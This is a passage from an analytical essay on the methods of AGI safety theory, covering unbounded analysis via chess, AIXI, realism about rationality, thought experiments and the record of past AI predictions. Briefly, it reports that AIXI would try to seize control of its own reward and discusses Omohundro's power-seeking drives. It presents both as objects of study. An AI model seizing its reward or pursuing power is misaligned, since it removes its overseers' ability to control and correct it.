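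The best reply on Wang's behalf is that baby AGIs would be weak, so early mistakes would be small. But what people learned from them might not hold for stronger systems. Someone who raises lion cubs learns that they are safe to play with, which stops being true as they grow. Similarly, a weak AI might behave well partly because it can't do much harm. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that a community of AGIs could correct any member that went wrong, but conceded that this would not protect against a member that suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest and changed its values at the same time.

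### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky's essay *unbounded analysis* defends a way of working on systems that nobody can build yet. The first step is to find a program that would solve the problem with unlimited computing power, leaving efficiency for later. He argues that if you can't find such a program, you are confused about what solving the problem involves.

His main example is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He correctly argued that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent can do as he likes. Poe considered his conclusion "susceptible of a mathematical demonstration,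 a priori".

A machine can plan for an opponent who moves freely by having a fixed response to everything he might do. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could find the best response in chess. Suppose White can play A or B, Black then has two replies, and the game ends. White will lose or win if it plays A, and draw or win if it plays B, depending on Black's reply. Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White, so A leads to a loss and B to a draw, and White should play B. A machine that reasoned backwards like this from the end of every possible game would play perfectly. The calculation is finite if a game counts as a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

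Shannon put the number of possible chess games at about 10^120. A machine that checked a million of them every second would need more than 10^106 years, so his solution did not show how to play well on a real computer. He suggested looking only a few moves ahead and judging the resulting positions by, for instance, counting each side's pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

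One of those ideas, alpha-beta pruning, helps even in the small example. If White has found that B guarantees a draw, and then finds a reply to A that makes White lose, White can skip the other reply to A. The number of positions skipped grows quickly with depth. If there are 35 possible moves in every position, looking three moves ahead for each player involves about 1.8 billion final positions. In the best case, pruning reduces this to about 86,000 without changing the answer.

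Yudkowsky suggests that Shannon understood the problem better than Poe mainly because Alonzo Church and Turing had since worked out what computation is. But the engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo had refuted Poe's argument before either of them did that work. In about 1912, he built an electrical machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a human player's lone king. The human could choose any legal move, as in the games Poe discussed. The machine could play only that ending, whereas Shannon's method covered the whole game.

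### What the method can miss

Trying to write the program, even on a whiteboard, exposes vague ideas. Someone might say that an ideal chess program chooses the move with the greatest "goodness" and give goodness a Greek letter. When they try to write the part that calculates goodness, they find they don't know how. Yudkowsky calls this the "Can I write code yet?" test.

He considers AIXI a turning point because its definition passes this test, at least for an agent that stands outside its world. When someone pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward, nobody could answer that they had meant a different agent. An exact definition ensures that people are arguing about the same thing, though it doesn't settle every question about AIXI's behaviour, as Hutter's own guesses show.

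Assuming unlimited computing power can also remove the part of the problem that matters. An agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals could, with enough computing power, simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would do. But the agent would have to be larger than its successor, so it could never use this method to approve anything more capable than itself. Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a requirement, in this case that the agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its every action. Researchers worked on this problem entirely on paper for about nine years, and even the best solution they found was unsatisfactory.

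A theorist can also miss the difficulty by merely naming it. For example, they might say that an agent considers the effects of its actions on the world, "plus" the effects of any damage to its own hardware, without saying how to calculate the second part. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to fill this gap. They wrote in *Embedded Agency* that they feel they really understand how an agent like AIXI works, and that they want to understand an agent that is part of its world equally well.

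Wang could object that a shortage of computing power makes intelligence necessary, so a method that assumes unlimited computing power leaves out the thing it is meant to study. Yudkowsky's claim still holds in one respect, because any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. Someone who can't describe a solution for the unlimited computer therefore can't describe one for the real computer either.

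But developers can specify how to train a network without knowing how the finished network works. So people could build an AGI while still confused about how it works. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore better as a reason to do theory before relying on an AGI than as a prediction about who will build one first.

### Does intelligence have a simple theory?

This method can work in general only if there is a theory to find. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, an online guide to the dispute, Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in 2018 for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Any object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. Biologists rely on the idea of fitness, but no short formula calculates an animal's fitness from its basic traits. Thick fur, for example, helps a fox in the Arctic but harms it in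 a desert. Ngo doubted that intelligence would prove as simple as momentum, partly because people, animals and neural networks all think in messy ways.

Some of his critics answered that fitness does have a mathematical theory. In a simple model, if the carriers of a gene leave 1% more offspring than everyone else, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers doubles in about 70 generations, whether the gene affects fur or eyesight. The theory doesn't predict which genes will be useful, so biologists must learn that by observation. A theory of intelligence might likewise describe learning in general and leave the details of each mind to experiment. This is a good answer to the claim that messy things have no theory, but it leaves open whether we could learn enough from such a theory to make an AGI safe.

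Shah doubted that theories of rationality would be useful. Programmers can ignore the transistors in a computer because each layer of the machine behaves almost exactly as expected. With a less precise theory, errors accumulate across layers. If each of five layers behaved as expected 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would do so only 59% of the time. Shah thought theories of rationality would stay too imprecise to build on in this way, and that real AGI systems would be several layers removed from them.

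Demski was more hopeful. He thought that knowing how to build an agent from first principles would also help people predict roughly what other systems will do, including trained networks. The guide suggests that Shah might also need the premise that even an exact theory may be hard to apply to systems built without it. Wang's complaint about AIXI is similar, and making the theory more precise doesn't answer it. A theory of how to build an agent doesn't constrain agents built differently, whereas Carnot's limit holds even for engines whose builders had never heard of him.

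Ngo became more sympathetic to the search. In Filan's 2022 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he called general intelligence a "pre-paradigmatic concept", meaning that people know roughly what it is but don't understand how it works. He hoped the concept would become precise, as the concept of energy did after the industrial revolution had begun. He has since said that his position has changed dramatically and that he now endorses something very close to the view he had criticised. No one has found the theory yet, so the disagreement is still about how promising the search is.

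### What does imagining a mind prove?

Some questions about possible designs can be answered without a complete theory. In a 1978 essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described AI as an inquiry into how intelligence is possible at all. Someone who designs a mechanism that can understand a story has found one answer, which this report calls an existence claim, even if human brains do it another way.

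Imagining a mechanism is much easier than designing one. For centuries, inventors drew wheels that are easy to picture turning forever but cannot do so. The wheels have weights on hinged arms, which swing outwards on one side and so pull harder on that side. But more of the weights are always on the other side, closer to the axle, and the two effects cancel.

Another philosopher, Peter van Inwagen, compared judging what is possible to judging distances by eye, which people can do well across a room but not for the moon. He thought everyone knows that a table could have stood somewhere else, but that we have no similar ability to tell whether there could be transparent iron. To imagine transparent iron properly, we would have to imagine how its atoms were arranged and why light passed through them.

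In 2017, Edouard Machery went further and argued that philosophers should largely stop relying on judgements about unusual imaginary cases. Experiments had found that these judgements can vary with the wording of a case, the order in which people read the cases, and people's backgrounds. But Machery and his colleagues also found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States broadly agreed about one famous kind of case, in which someone's belief is true only by luck.

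Imagining a superintelligence that wants only paperclips does little to show that one is possible, because what we imagine leaves out nearly everything about how it would work. The same is true of imagining transparent iron, though not of imagining a table in a different place. Being unable to imagine such a mind is also weak evidence that it is impossible. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, and he was wrong.

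A working program is better evidence than a mental picture because it can't leave out any step it needs. If we take a program that searches for ways to win at chess and make it score a loss as a win, the same search will look for ways to lose. This shows that one kind of skill can serve opposite goals, though only in chess. A proof also shows more than a mental picture does, and it can extend the point to agents nobody could build, such as the version of AIXI that minimises its reward. Neither result shows that engineers could build a superintelligence with any goal they liked.

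Programs are less useful for showing that something will never happen. Running a program shows only what it did in the situations we tried, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking what it would do in all the others. Failing to write a program also doesn't show that none exists, since the people trying may have missed something.

### How well have such predictions turned out?

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined how reliable past reasoning about future AI had been. They restated each prediction so that events could prove it wrong, looked for its hidden assumptions, and asked how convincing it should have seemed at the time. They also tested some trends by imagining a slightly different history. For example, if an early industrial revolution in ancient Greece would have broken a supposed law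 of progress, the law depends on unstated assumptions.

Predictions of when AI would arrive have a poor record. In a collection of 95 of them, experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did, and more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and colleagues then studied five famous predictions in detail.

| Prediction | Verdict in 2014 |
|---|---|
| The Dartmouth proposal (1955): ten people could make significant progress on machine intelligence in one summer | Very plausible at the time, but badly wrong |
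| Hubert Dreyfus (1965): early success in AI would give way to unexpected difficulties | Largely right, and often for the right reasons, but too confident about the limits of digital computers |
| John Searle (1980): following a program is not enough for understanding | No direct prediction about performance, but his intuitions suggest some |
| Ray Kurzweil (1999): many forecasts for 2009 | 42% correct, according to nine volunteers |
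| Omohundro (2008): advanced AIs will have certain drives | Nearly certain that they *could*, unproven that they very likely *would* |

The first two show how hard it can be to choose whom to believe. The Dartmouth group included leading experts with a careful plan, while Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that trusting the experts over Dreyfus would have been reasonable but mistaken.

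Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following written instructions. The answers are perfect, but Searle thought nobody in the room understands them. Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the intuitions behind his argument: philosophical progress on understanding may help people design better AIs, symbolic AI will fail, and a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does. They counted the first two as correct because the field had moved away from symbolic AI. That shift supports the second prediction, but it doesn't show that philosophers helped.

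Armstrong and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the third prediction. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. GPT-4.5 runs on ordinary digital hardware, so the result counts against the prediction. But nobody has put comparable effort into a machine made of brain-like parts. Armstrong and colleagues had also assumed that it is harder to simulate understanding without having it, and Searle could reject that assumption and keep his argument.

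The claim that most AGIs would have the drives Omohundro described is stronger than the claim that some would, and there are several reasons to doubt it. Many people turn down power or show little interest in becoming more rational. Inconsistent agents may also lose little in practice, an objection that applies to the coherence arguments too. An agent might even avoid becoming a strict utility maximiser for fear of losing values it had not yet expressed. Armstrong and colleagues suggested treating Omohundro's theory as a simplified model, like supply and demand in economics. Designers could then explain how and why their own AI would differ from it.

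They also noted that critics kept proposing easy ways to avoid dangerous AI, and that defenders of the theory had found a flaw each time. This is weaker evidence than it seems if the defenders also decided what counted as a flaw. The five cases were also famous rather than randomly sampled, so they can't show how often philosophical predictions succeed in general.

Some of the verdicts now look different. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that none of the Dartmouth group's tasks had been completed, including getting machines to use language. Language models have since become fluent, though not quite in the way the group imagined. The group assumed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Developers instead precisely described a learning process, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had described. Kurzweil's record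 got worse, as volunteers in a similar assessment that Armstrong organised in 2020 judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 false.

Language models have also reopened an argument about the early safety theorists. In his exchange with Wang, Muehlhauser had said that we don't know how to tell a superintelligent machine to do what we want. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected it to be very hard to get human values into a form that a computer could use, and that GPT-4 already judged everyday moral questions about as well as most people. They replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. Both sides quoted the same old essays. Nobody had turned the original claim into a testable prediction in advance, so a model that understood people well could not settle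 whether the claim was wrong.
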